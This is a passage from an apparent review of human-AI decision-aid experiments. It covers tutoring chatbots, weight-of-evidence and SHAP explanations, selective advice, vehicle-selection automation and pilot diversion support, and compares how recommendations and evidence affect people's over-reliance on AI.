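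Hiding a recommendation is technically easy, but predicting people's mistakes requires data on how they decide without help. A hospital that introduces an AI to improve on its existing guidelines could use those guidelines to predict what people would decide without the AI. In other settings, the data may be harder to find, and people's decisions may change once they start using the aid.

The benefit also varied with actively open-minded thinking, a tendency to consider evidence against one's own views. Among people who saw the contrast with the predicted answer, those who scored high on this trait got 52% on the later test, while those who scored low got 42%. Unlike in the earlier exercise experiments, need for cognition made no significant difference to how well contrastive explanations worked.

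### Mathematics practice with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested chatbots on nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025). The pupils had a real reason to learn, unlike the participants in the exercise experiments.

The pupils were in grades 9 to 11 and took part in four 90-minute sessions during the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on their own, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem was very similar to one of the practice problems. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions for the practice period:

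- Pupils in the control group had their notes and textbook.
- Pupils with GPT Base also had a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4. Its instructions were to tutor the pupil and follow the pupil's requests, so it usually gave a solution when asked.
- Pupils with GPT Tutor had a chatbot that also ran on GPT-4, but with instructions to ask for the pupil's work so far, give hints step by step and never reveal the full solution.

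| Average score | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

These figures add the estimated effect of each chatbot to the control group's average. Relative to the control group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but made no significant difference to exam scores.

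So the chatbot that withheld solutions avoided the harm, but it did not teach pupils more than their textbooks did. This is a weaker result than the explanation-only aid achieved in the nutrition experiments. Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam.

### Hints or teachers' notes?

GPT Tutor withheld solutions, but it also had information that GPT Base lacked, and either difference may have contributed to its better exam results. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the study, reproduces GPT Tutor's instructions for a problem about parallel lines. They included the correct equation, the steps to reach it, and the mistakes that teachers expected, such as misreading the slope of the original line as 2, with guidance on how to respond to each one.

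This mattered because GPT-4 was often wrong. When asked each practice problem ten times, GPT Base gave the right answer only 51% of the time. Pupils with GPT Tutor got hints instead of solutions, and the guidance they received was also correct and drew on their teachers' experience.

Bastani and colleagues investigated whether GPT Base harmed learning because it misled pupils or because they copied from it. They estimated how its error rate on each problem affected scores. Its errors greatly reduced practice scores. On problems where it made no errors, GPT Base would have raised practice scores by about 36 percentage points, similar to the 34 points for GPT Tutor. So GPT Tutor's advantage during practice seems to have come mainly from the correct solutions in its instructions.

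On the exam, however, pupils did not do significantly worse on problems that matched the practice problems the chatbot often got wrong. They should have done worse if its wrong reasoning had misled them. Their practice scores also suffered about as much from the chatbot's mistakes in arithmetic as from its mistakes in reasoning, although the arithmetic should have been easier to check. Both findings suggest that pupils were copying answers without following the steps.

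The pupils' messages are consistent with this. Pupils with GPT Base most often just asked for the answer. Those with GPT Tutor sent more messages per problem, and more often tried their own answer or asked for help with a step. Practice scores counted towards final grades, so pupils who could get a solution had a good reason to copy it.

Copying is therefore the more likely explanation for the harm, but the evidence isn't conclusive. In the same analysis, the estimated loss on the exam for problems where GPT Base made no errors was 3.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. That is too uncertain to show that a chatbot with perfect answers would have harmed learning. The analysis also doesn't show whether GPT Tutor would have worked without the teachers' notes. The experiment needed a fourth group to test that, with a chatbot that had the notes but gave full solutions on request.

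That missing group would also be the closest match to a current chatbot. Models have improved since 2023, so wrong answers to school problems are now a much smaller concern, but students also have more reason to copy answers that are reliable.

Another study suggests that complete solutions can help people learn mathematics. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), 274 participants practised with worked solutions from ChatGPT, with help written by human tutors, or with no help. Average learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's solutions and 1.85% with no help. A worked solution contains the answer, so seeing the answer did not prevent learning here. This fits the research on worked examples that Trattner summarises. How people use a solution probably matters more than whether they can see it, and hiding the answer is one way to stop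 them from copying it.

These tests all took place shortly after practice. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which more than 6,000 middle-school pupils practised mathematics on software, with or without AI support, and took a test one week later. Pupils with AI support worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but answered a larger share of them correctly. Because the comparison group had no AI support, the experiment can't isolate the effect of withholding answers.

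### Withholding advice on some decisions

An aid that withholds advice on some decisions may also change how people treat the advice it does give. The accuracy policy in the exercise experiments withheld advice selectively, but the experiments did not separate this effect from the benefit of removing bad advice.

In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), participants made a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or withheld advice on some. The researchers told participants that the selective AI would not always advise, but picked at random which decisions it advised on, so its advice was no better than the other AI's. Participants never found out whether they or the AI had been right.

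Selective advice made people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance more likely to accept the advice they received, but tended to have the opposite effect on others. When the AI advised on every decision, the first group accepted less of its advice as the experiment went on, even though all of it was sound. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's advice with one's own judgement, an effort that selective advice reduced.

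Gajos and Mamykina wanted to make people think more, whereas selective advice seems to have helped confident users by giving them less to think about. The finance experiment did not measure learning. Because its advice was always good, accepting more of it tended to improve decisions. With an aid that is sometimes wrong, accepting more advice could mean more over-reliance.

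## House prices and incomes: evidence for and against each answer

Most explanations in the experiments so far supported only the answer the model had chosen. Miller wanted aids to give evidence for and against every option instead. Two experiments from 2024 tested this idea on judgements that need no special training: whether a house has a low, medium or high price, and whether a person earns more than the median income. People who saw evidence on every option scored better than people who saw a recommendation when judging house prices, but not when judging incomes.

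### Weight of evidence

To give evidence on every option, an aid has to turn a model's calculations into separate points for and against each answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the new XAI*, did this with a measure called weight of evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) traces the measure to Charles Peirce in 1878 and credits I. J. Good with popularising it. For a possible answer *h* and a feature *x* of the case, the weight of evidence is

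log [ P(*x* | *h*) / P(*x* | not *h*) ]

The top of the fraction is the probability of finding this feature if *h* is the right answer, and the bottom is the probability of finding it if *h* is wrong. Suppose 60% of low-priced houses and 20% of all other houses have a poor kitchen. The weight of a poor kitchen in favour of "low" is then log(0.6/0.2) = log 3, or about 1.1 using natural logarithms. A positive weight supports the answer, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero makes no difference.

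The weight also determines how far the feature should change someone's belief. By Bayes' rule, the log of the odds after seeing the evidence equals the log of the odds beforehand plus the weight. If a third of all houses are low-priced, the odds that a house is low-priced start at 1 to 2, which has a log of −0.69. Adding 1.10 gives 0.41, or odds of 3 to 2, so the poor kitchen raises the probability from 33% to 60%.

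The weights of several features add up, so a bar chart can show each one separately. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) describes Good's proof that weight of evidence is the only measure, up to a constant, with this property and a few others. But each feature's weight must account for the features already counted. If most poor kitchens are in old houses, weighing kitchen and age separately counts some of the same information twice. The classifier that Le and colleagues used assumes that features are independent, so its charts don't correct for this overlap.

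### Three versions of the aid

Le and colleagues trained their classifier on houses in Ames, Iowa, divided equally into low, medium and high prices. They recruited 302 people online and showed them 12 houses, each described by six features: quality of construction, age, location, kitchen quality, fireplaces and central air conditioning. For each house, people divided 100 points among the three price ranges according to how likely they thought each was. The researchers told them in the instructions that construction, age and location mattered most, because an owner can't easily change them, and that the aid was sometimes wrong.

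Everyone saw the six features, and the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the aid:

- **Recommendation with evidence** (102 people). The screen gave the model's predicted price range and a bar chart of the weights for and against it.
- **Explanation only** (99 people). The screen showed the same bar chart but not the price range it referred to.
- **Evidence for all three price ranges** (101 people). A menu let people switch between three bar charts, one for each price range, and the screen gave no prediction.

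The model was right on six of the 12 houses. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was confident about half of its correct predictions and half of its wrong ones. Participants did not know how often it was right.

The researchers scored people's answers with the Brier score, where lower is better. It squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who gives a statement a 70% chance of being true scores 0.09 (0.3²) if it is true and 0.49 (0.7²) if it is false.

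| Average per person | Recommendation with evidence | Explanation only | Evidence for all three price ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Over-reliance | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Under-reliance | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time for the task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People who saw evidence for all three price ranges had significantly better Brier scores than either other group, though the effects were small (*r* = 0.20 and 0.25). Both ways of withholding the recommendation reduced over-reliance by about 20 percentage points. Under-reliance more than doubled when people saw only the evidence for a hidden answer, but it rose by less than seven percentage points when they saw evidence for every price range. The differences in time were not significant.

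A better Brier score doesn't necessarily mean that people chose the right price range more often. Le and colleagues applied the score to the likelihood that people gave their chosen range. Someone who gave each range a likelihood of about a third and guessed would average 0.22, better than any of the three groups. A group can therefore improve its score just by being less sure of its wrong answers. This is still useful, since someone who doubts an answer may look for more information. But people had no financial reason to report their doubts accurately, because the bonus depended only on giving the right range the highest likelihood for at least nine of the 12 houses.

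The comparison with the recommendation group also changed two things at once. People with evidence for all three ranges saw no recommendation and could open two charts that the recommendation group didn't have. Those charts might have helped just as much alongside a recommendation. A fourth group with all three charts and the recommendation would have shown whether withholding the recommendation contributed anything.

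### Evidence for an unnamed answer

One training example suggests why the explanation-only version worked badly. The house was 58 years old, with average construction and two fireplaces, and every bar in the chart was positive. The instructions explained, by elimination, that the bars supported the hidden answer, "medium". Average construction would not support a high price. If the answer had been "low", the age of the house would have counted more strongly and the fireplaces would have counted against it.

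People can follow this reasoning only if they already know how each feature affects prices, and someone who knows that can judge the house without the chart. In the nutrition experiments, by contrast, a fact about avocados pointed directly to one of two meals. Le and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why their explanation-only aid did worse than the one Gajos and Mamykina tested.

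A second experiment supports this account. In it, 95 new participants did the same task but also wrote down their reasons for each choice. The researchers ran this experiment separately because giving reasons makes people think harder, which could have changed the main results. They sorted 1,031 usable responses by whether people had relied on the aid's evidence or only on the features of the house. People who saw evidence for an unnamed answer often ignored it and relied on the features. People who saw evidence for all three ranges cited it more often than either other group did on all but two of the houses.

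In the main experiment, the explanation-only group also gave their aid the worst ratings for trust, difficulty, complexity, sense of control and willingness to use it often. The other two groups' ratings did not differ significantly from each other. So people did not seem to mind not getting a recommendation as long as they could tell what the evidence was about.

If the explanation-only group mostly ignored the aid, its results may roughly match how people would have done without one. Its over-reliance rate of 54.2% would then mostly reflect people making the same mistakes as the model on their own. In that case, evidence for all three ranges brought people closer to the model's correct predictions without bringing them closer to its wrong ones. But the experiment had no unaided group, so this is only a plausible guess.

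### Misleading evidence

Showing people evidence for every option did not protect them when that evidence was misleading. For one house, every bar for "medium" was positive and the chart for "high" had strong negative bars. The actual price was high, but everyone who saw these charts chose "medium".

This could happen because the charts and the hidden prediction came from the same model. When the three price ranges are equally common, the model predicts the one with the largest total weight. Anyone who compares the totals can therefore work out the recommendation, and if the model is confidently wrong, all the charts will point them to the wrong answer. An aid that gets its evidence from elsewhere, such as documents or past cases, wouldn't necessarily make the same mistake.

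The charts were more helpful when the model was unsure. For another house, "low" and "medium" had similar amounts of evidence for and against them. Participants noticed this, and some went back to the house's features to decide. Someone who saw only a prediction of "low" and the evidence for it could not have known that "medium" was nearly as likely. Evidence for every option may therefore help people mainly with the mistakes a model makes when it is uncertain. An aid could also convey this uncertainty by showing a probability beside its recommendation, but Le and colleagues did not test this.

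People can also correct misleading evidence if they know which features to discount. Le and colleagues express this by multiplying each weight by a number for how important the person considers the feature:

total for *h* = Σ *γᵢ* × woe(*h* | *xᵢ*)

In their example, a clinician examines an image of a skin lesion. If the model gives a large weight to dense hair, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis, the clinician can set *γ* to zero for that feature and keep the rest of the evidence. A recommendation doesn't allow this because it already combines all the weights. But the clinician has to know that hair is irrelevant, and someone who wrongly discounts a useful feature will make the evidence worse.

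### When withholding the recommendation pays

The model in this experiment was wrong half the time, far more often than most organisations would accept. The published rates of over-reliance and under-reliance allow a rough estimate of what would happen with a more accurate model. The calculation below is not from Le and colleagues. It assumes that the rates stay the same however accurate the model is, and that everyone who departs from a wrong prediction picks the right answer. The second assumption is as favourable as possible to withholding the recommendation, because it counts every avoided case of over-reliance as a correct answer.

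Rearranging the formula from the loan example gives the level of model accuracy, *p*, at which withholding the recommendation makes no difference:

*p* = fall in over-reliance / (fall in over-reliance + rise in under-reliance)

Compared with the recommendation, the explanation-only aid lowered over-reliance by 73.9 − 54.2 = 19.7 points and raised under-reliance by 41.3 − 17.8 = 23.5 points. This gives

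*p* = 19.7 / (19.7 + 23.5) = 0.456

So the explanation-only aid leads to more correct decisions only if the model is right less than about 46% of the time.

Evidence for all three price ranges lowered over-reliance by 73.9 − 53.3 = 20.6 points and raised under-reliance by 24.4 − 17.8 = 6.6 points. The break-even point is

*p* = 20.6 / (20.6 + 6.6) = 0.757

This design therefore does better than the recommendation as long as the model is right less than about 76% of the time.

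| Estimated correct decisions under these assumptions | Recommendation with evidence | Explanation only | Evidence for all three price ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right 50% of the time | 54% | 52% | 61% |
| Model right 75% of the time | 68% | 56% | 68% |
| Model right 90% of the time | 77% | 57% | 73% |

With three price ranges, however, someone who rejects a wrong prediction can still choose the other wrong range. If only half of these rejections led to the right range, the break-even points would fall to about 30% for the explanation-only aid and 61% for the aid that gives evidence on all three ranges.

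The paper defines over-reliance in two ways, so it is unclear how much this matters. The written definition is the share of the model's wrong predictions on which a person made the same prediction. The formula counts every wrong answer a person gave when the model was wrong, whether or not it matched the model's. If the researchers used the formula, everyone not counted as over-relying was right, and the figures of 46% and 76% don't depend on the favourable assumption. If they used the written definition, those figures are upper limits.

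The estimate for evidence on all three ranges is also imprecise. Given how much people varied, the 6.6-point rise in under-reliance has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 11.9 points. That uncertainty alone means the break-even point could be anywhere from 63% to 94%. The estimate for the explanation-only aid is less fragile in practice, because few organisations would install a model that is wrong more than half the time.

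The weakest part of the calculation is probably its assumption of constant rates. People who used a model that was right 90% of the time might come to trust it more, which would lower under-reliance and raise over-reliance. The mix of confident and uncertain mistakes would also change. The researchers chose houses so that half of the model's mistakes were confident, and showing evidence for every option helps less with confident mistakes. If a model's mistakes were mostly uncertain, showing evidence for every option could be more attractive even at high accuracy.

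### Estimating incomes

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested a similar design with a better model and, unlike Le and colleagues, included a group without an aid. 375 people in Germany estimated the probability that each of four real people earned more than the median income, which was €1,615 a month after tax. They saw 20 facts about each person, taken from a German household survey, including age, height, education, working hours, smoking and satisfaction with life. Participants received £3 plus a bonus of up to £6 based on their Brier score. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25 and get no bonus.

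Because there were only two possible answers, evidence against a high income was also evidence for a low one. Kornowicz measured this evidence with SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a method that divides a model's prediction among its input features. It starts from the model's average prediction and calculates how much each feature moves the prediction up or down. A feature's effect can depend on which others the model already takes into account, so SHAP averages it over every order in which the features could be added.

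Suppose the average prediction is a 50% chance of a high income. Knowing only that a person has a degree raises it to 70%, knowing only that they work full-time raises it to 60%, and knowing both raises it to 76%. The degree adds 20 points if it comes first and 16 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 18. Full-time work adds 10 points or 6, so its value is 8. The two values add up to the whole rise of 26 points.

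In an early trial, people had trouble understanding bar charts of this evidence, so Kornowicz added a summary written by the language model GPT-4o. For one person, the arguments against a high income included being young, having no degree and smoking, while the arguments for it included being male, working full-time and being tall.

The five groups saw different kinds of help:

- no aid (62 people)
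- a recommendation, in the form of the model's estimated probability (77 people)
- the evidence for and against a high income (64 people)
- both the recommendation and the evidence (81 people)
- the evidence on request, with one button for the arguments in favour and another for those against (91 people)

The last version was meant to be closest to Miller's proposal, because people chose what to look at and when.

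| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate | People who mentioned at least one fact about the person | Average number of facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0.200 | 41.3 | 92% | 3.08 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41.2 | 66% | 2.01 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56.4 | 59% | 1.69 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57.2 | 51% | 1.89 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 51.7 | 55% | 1.59 |

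The differences in Brier scores were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.154). Kornowicz had predicted that people with evidence on request would make the best estimates, but they had the worst average score. The model scored 0.178 on the same cases, so people who saw only its probability did about as well as if they had copied it every time.

These results don't show that all five designs are equally good. Kornowicz chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized difference, so the study could easily have missed smaller ones. Scores also varied most among people who could request evidence. A minority who were confident and wrong could have raised that group's average considerably, but the rank-based statistical test limited the influence of extreme scores.

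It is hard to explain why the buttons would have made people's estimates worse. People who never pressed them were in the same position as the group without an aid, which averaged 0.200, and people who pressed both saw the same material as the evidence-only group, which averaged 0.185. Both averages are better than the button group's 0.230. Opening only one side may have misled some people, but most opened both, so chance is at least as likely an explanation.

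### Did people use the evidence?

Of the 91 participants with buttons, 57 (62.6%) opened the evidence on both sides for all four people. They usually pressed the two buttons within a few seconds of each other. This looks much more like opening everything available before starting to think than like Miller's picture of someone who forms a hunch and then calls up evidence to test it. The other 34 participants skipped some of the evidence, even though a better estimate would have earned them more money.

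All three groups with evidence took significantly longer than the groups without it, by about 10 to 16 seconds per estimate, but didn't report significantly more mental effort. The extra time suggests that people read at least some of the evidence, but their estimates weren't significantly better.

After the fourth estimate, Kornowicz asked people to describe how they made their decisions. Those without an aid mentioned about three facts on average, such as education, age or part-time work, while those with any kind of aid averaged two or fewer. Kornowicz sees this as a sign that people had left some of the thinking to the AI. If so, withholding the recommendation did not prevent it, because the groups that saw only evidence mentioned no more facts than the group that saw only the recommendation.

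However, the number of facts people mention is a doubtful measure of how much they think. Someone who carefully compared the arguments on both sides might write "I weighed the AI's pros and cons" and mention no facts. About half of the people in each group with evidence mentioned the AI, and may have done so instead of listing facts. People also described all four decisions together from memory. The answers show that aids changed how people described their decisions, but are weaker evidence that people thought less.

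### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies arises because they compared different conditions. Le and colleagues' recommendation group also saw evidence, so it is closest to the people in the income study who saw both. Those people scored 0.201, while people who saw the same evidence without the recommendation scored 0.185. That difference wasn't significant, but it is in the same direction as the result for house prices. The best average score in the income study came from people who saw a recommendation without evidence, and the house-price study had no such group.

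The studies' findings on time are also consistent when the comparison is the same. In the income study, people took longer with evidence than without it. In the house-price study, all three groups had at least one chart to read, which may be why their times were so similar.

The income study doesn't establish that adding evidence to a recommendation made estimates worse, but there is a possible mechanism. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people classify prices with an AI that either did or did not explain its recommendations. Explanations were directly associated with fewer cases of people giving up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one. But they also increased trust in the AI's competence and led people to see it as more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more of these mistakes. Evidence next to a recommendation can therefore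 help people check the recommendation but also make them less inclined to check it.

The two studies also differed in the form of the recommendation. In the house-price study it was a single label, such as "low", whether the model was nearly certain or barely favoured that answer. In the income study it was a probability, such as 73%. One advantage of showing evidence for every option is that it reveals the model's uncertainty, but people in the income study could already see that uncertainty in the recommendation. They also had to answer with a probability, so they could copy the model's number.

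The model's accuracy probably mattered too. The house-price model was right on only half of the cases, which made a recommendation unusually harmful. In Kornowicz's income task, each person saw four cases drawn from a set of 20, and the model was right on 15 of the 20. By the earlier calculation, people using a model that accurate would do about as well with evidence for every option as with a recommendation. The calculation's close match with Kornowicz's result is partly luck, because its rates came from a different task, but a recommendation should compare better with evidence when the model is right more often. The income model also scored only slightly better than people without help (0.178 against 0.200), which left little room for any aid to improve their scores.

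The evidence in the house-price study was also easier to use. People had six familiar features to consider, while the income study had 20, and it isn't obvious how much height or smoking should affect an estimate of someone's income. A set of charts also let people compare price ranges that a single chart left out, since there were three, whereas the income study had only two income levels, so evidence for one also counted against the other. Miller's example of a clinician choosing among several diagnoses is closer to the house-price task because it also involves more than two options.

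Kornowicz points to two further differences. House prices have no single true value, whereas the survey recorded people's actual incomes. The house-price aid also opened with the chart for "low", which could have influenced people before they looked at the others, while the income aid with buttons showed no evidence at first. These differences could have changed the size of the effects, but neither obviously explains why evidence would help in one study and not in the other.

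To settle the question, a single experiment would need to use the same cases throughout, vary the recommendation and the evidence separately, and include models of different accuracy. For now, the house-price result is better evidence that people benefit from comparing options than that they benefit from not seeing the answer.

### Similar accuracy, different mistakes

Two designs can lead to the same number of correct decisions but different kinds of mistakes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested for this with a word puzzle. Their 290 participants saw 16 words and decided whether a given theme connected some of them. The puzzles included words that suggested a false theme. GPT-4 generated the AI's outputs, which the researchers arranged to be right 70% of the time.

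The study compared five groups of people: those with no aid, a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or evidence without a recommendation. Everyone judged ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. Brier scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The group with evidence but no recommendation was the slowest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for the group with only a recommendation.

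Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they require before saying "yes". It uses two rates: the share of real themes that people accept (*H*) and the share of false themes that they accept (*F*). A function *Z* converts each rate to a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. The two measures are

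*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

A higher *d*′ means people are better at telling real themes from false ones. A positive *c* means they lean towards "no", and a negative *c* means they lean towards "yes". For example, someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 16% of false ones has a *d*′ of about 1 and a *c* of about 0.5. Someone who accepts 84% of real themes and 50% of false ones has the same *d*′ but a *c* of about −0.5. If half the themes are real, both people are right 67% of the time, but most of the first person's errors are rejecting real themes, while most of the second person's are accepting false ones.

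Compared with people who had no aid, all three groups with a recommendation required significantly less evidence before accepting a theme. Their *c* was 0.19 lower with the recommendation alone, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with the tools for exploring alternatives. For people given evidence but no recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which was not significant. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but this knowledge did not affect how much evidence they required.

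Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias". People in this experiment started with a strong tendency to say "no", with a baseline *c* of 1.16, and the recommendations moved them closer to the neutral value of zero. Whether that is harmful depends on which is worse, accepting a false theme or missing a real one. The shift would be a serious problem in a criminal investigation, where accepting a false match could mean accusing an innocent person, but it would be welcome in screening for a dangerous disease.

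Another weakness in the case for evidence alone is that people who saw only evidence may not have differed from those who saw the bare recommendation. The two groups were 0.10 apart, and each group's difference from the unaided group had a standard error of 0.06. The gap between evidence alone and the recommendation with an explanation was larger, at 0.25. This fits the income study, where showing evidence next to a recommendation may have been the least promising way to use it.

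## Uninhabited vehicles and flight diversions

The house-price experiment changed the evidence and the recommendation together, so it could not show which mattered. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, University of Western Australia, 2025) varied them separately in a task about choosing vehicles for military missions. Without recommendations, people were slightly better at spotting errors in the aid's information. But they made better and faster choices with recommendations, and the extra information clearly improved their choices only when a recommendation came with it.

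Gegoff and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had separated the two, although the 1990 aircraft-identification experiment had used the same four combinations with far fewer people.

### Choosing a vehicle for a mission

In each mission, participants saw a map with a search area and two uninhabited vehicles, which could be aircraft, ground vehicles or boats. They had 60 seconds to choose the better one. Each vehicle had three scores: how long it would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use. Lower was better on all three. The mission determined how much each score counted, for example 45% for time, 45% for discoverability and 10% for fuel.

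Symbols on the map marked conditions such as traffic, which raised or lowered a vehicle's score only if its route passed through them. For example, if one vehicle needs 20 minutes and the other 24, traffic that adds six minutes to the first one's route makes the second faster. Participants had to make every such correction and then weigh the three scores against each other. The map showed all the facts they needed, and the aid did only some of the arithmetic.

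The 142 participants, all students, saw one of three amounts of added information:

- **None** (46 people). They had only the map and the weightings.
- **Medium** (48 people). Bar charts also showed each vehicle's three scores after the aid's corrections.
- **High** (48 people). The charts also showed which conditions the aid had counted and how much each one had added or subtracted.

Everyone completed 60 missions with a recommended vehicle and 60 without. In the missions without one, the charts were information-only automation.

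The aid sometimes overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect. In 17.5% of missions, the mistake made it recommend the wrong vehicle. In roughly another one in six missions, the charts contained an error that did not change which vehicle appeared better. After each choice, people with charts also had to judge whether the information was accurate. They then found out whether both answers were right.

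### Better choices with the recommendation

| | No recommendation | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices without added information | About 84% | About 86% |
| Correct choices with added information | 86% | 91% |
| Average time for a correct choice with added information | 18.9 s | 17.0 s |
| Correct judgements of whether the information was accurate | 94% | 93% |

The two approximate figures are estimates from the published averages and test results. Across all three groups, recommendations raised accuracy from 85% to 89% and cut the average time for a correct choice from 17.4 to 16.1 seconds. They did not significantly change how demanding people found the task.

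People who had both the recommendation and the added information did best, with 91% correct. They did better than they would have by always following the aid, which recommended the right vehicle only 82.5% of the time, and better than people who worked without a recommendation. Designers of explained recommendations hope for this result, but few experiments on AI explanations have produced it.

Gegoff and colleagues also used signal detection theory to measure how well people told right recommendations from wrong ones. The added information improved this ability, with *d*′ ranging from 1.97 to 2.53 across the groups. At those two values, someone with no leaning towards accepting or rejecting advice would judge about 84% and 90% of recommendations correctly. The information also made people more inclined to agree with the aid. In a meta-analysis summarised in *Transparent systems, opaque results*,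 information about how automation works likewise improved accuracy but increased people's dependence on the automation.

The finding that information helped only alongside a recommendation is less secure. In two separate planned comparisons, the added information significantly improved accuracy with recommendations but not without them. However, the two effects did not differ significantly from each other (*p* = 0.28). Scores varied so much that the experiment could easily have missed a gain of four or five points in the missions without recommendations, about the size of the gain it found with them. The better-supported conclusion is that hiding the recommendation did not make the information more useful, contrary to what Gegoff and colleagues had predicted.

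More information didn't always take longer to use. Correct choices took 14.2 seconds with no added information, 19.9 with the medium amount and 15.7 with the high amount. Gegoff and colleagues think the high-information charts were quicker to use than the medium ones because their symbols were simple. To check a score with the medium charts, people had to redo the whole sum, but with the high-information charts they could compare the aid's steps with the map.

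### Why closer checking may not lead to better choices

Without a recommendation, checking improved only from 93% to 94%, about half a mission in 60, while correct choices fell from 91% to 86%, or three missions. Even if people did examine the charts more closely, this could not have made up for losing the recommendation.

Finding an error also isn't enough to choose a vehicle. Suppose the aid overlooks the traffic in the earlier example, so its chart shows the first vehicle as faster. Someone who notices can immediately answer correctly when asked whether the information is accurate. To choose a vehicle, they still have to add the six minutes, compare the times again and weigh the result against discoverability and fuel.

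A recommendation may make checking more useful. When the charts are right, the recommendation saves people the final weighing of the options. Because there are only two vehicles, rejecting a wrong recommendation is enough to select the right one, though people still have to judge whether an error is large enough to matter. Gegoff and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, the recommendation's advantage should shrink when there are many options, because rejecting one leaves several others.

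The experiment may also have understated how much recommendations discourage checking. People with charts had to judge the accuracy of the information in every mission, whether or not they saw a recommendation, and they got feedback each time. An operator at work might never have to make that judgment, and might stop checking once a recommendation appears. The participants were also novices with about 35 minutes of training, so experts might get more from the charts alone.

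Later studies of this vehicle task varied the information shown but kept the recommendation. In *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025), explanatory information improved people's use of automated advice only if they were good at controlling their attention. People who struggle to take in the charts may therefore gain little from them, which would be a particular problem if they had no other help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let operators choose how much information to see, but this made them no more accurate than a fixed amount did. Neither this result nor the income study with buttons supports Miller's expectation that people would benefit from asking for the information they wanted.

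### Supporting pilots before an emergency

Each mission in the vehicle task was a new problem, shown in full on the screen. Pilots, by contrast, usually have time to prepare for a diversion, which means landing at a different airport. They may have to divert if an engine fails, a passenger falls ill or the destination closes. During normal flight, they keep track of the weather and nearby airports so that they have a plan ready.

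In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) argue that a recommendation that appears only in an emergency makes pilots reason backward, starting with the suggested airport and looking for reasons to accept or reject it. In forward reasoning, pilots start with the facts and work towards a choice. To encourage this, Zhang and colleagues designed continuous support, which draws attention to possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight but never recommends an airport.

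They tested it on 32 professional pilots, who had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each pilot used a desktop flight simulator with a tablet beside it. The tablet showed a map and a table of airports, with the runway, the weather, the flying time and the fuel that would remain on arrival. There were four versions, with eight pilots each:

- **Table only.** The table appeared when the emergency happened, with no evaluation of the airports.
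- **Recommendations.** When the emergency happened, the system ranked the airports and recommended up to three. Yellow and red highlights marked criteria that an airport barely met or failed to meet.
- **Continuous support.** The table and highlights were available from the start of the flight. In an emergency, the highlights changed to suit the problem. A crosswind that is normally acceptable might become a concern after an engine failure, for example.
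- **Both.** Pilots had continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

The system ranked airports with a hand-tuned formula that added weighted scores, not with a trained model. The table-only version was also an aid, because it gathered information that pilots normally collect from several places. It automated only the first stage of the four-stage model. No group used only present-day cockpit tools, so the study compared different kinds of help.

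### When the system left out something important

Each pilot handled three emergencies. In the first, an engine failed soon after take-off from Geneva, and 30 of the 32 pilots chose Paris Charles de Gaulle. In the second, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and 31 chose Casablanca. The system favoured the same airports, but nearly all the pilots who had only the table chose them too, so these choices show little about whether pilots relied on the system.

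The third emergency tested whether pilots would consider a factor missing from the system. They were flying to Hamburg when a power cut closed the airport. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, a common alternative with good connections to Hamburg. But many other aircraft would also divert there, and Hanover was running out of room. The system had no information about traffic, and the researchers had told pilots that it used only the information in the table. They had also encouraged pilots to think about anything they would consider on a real flight.

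| Pilots out of eight | Table only | Recommendations | Continuous support | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose another airport and gave Hanover's traffic as a reason | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

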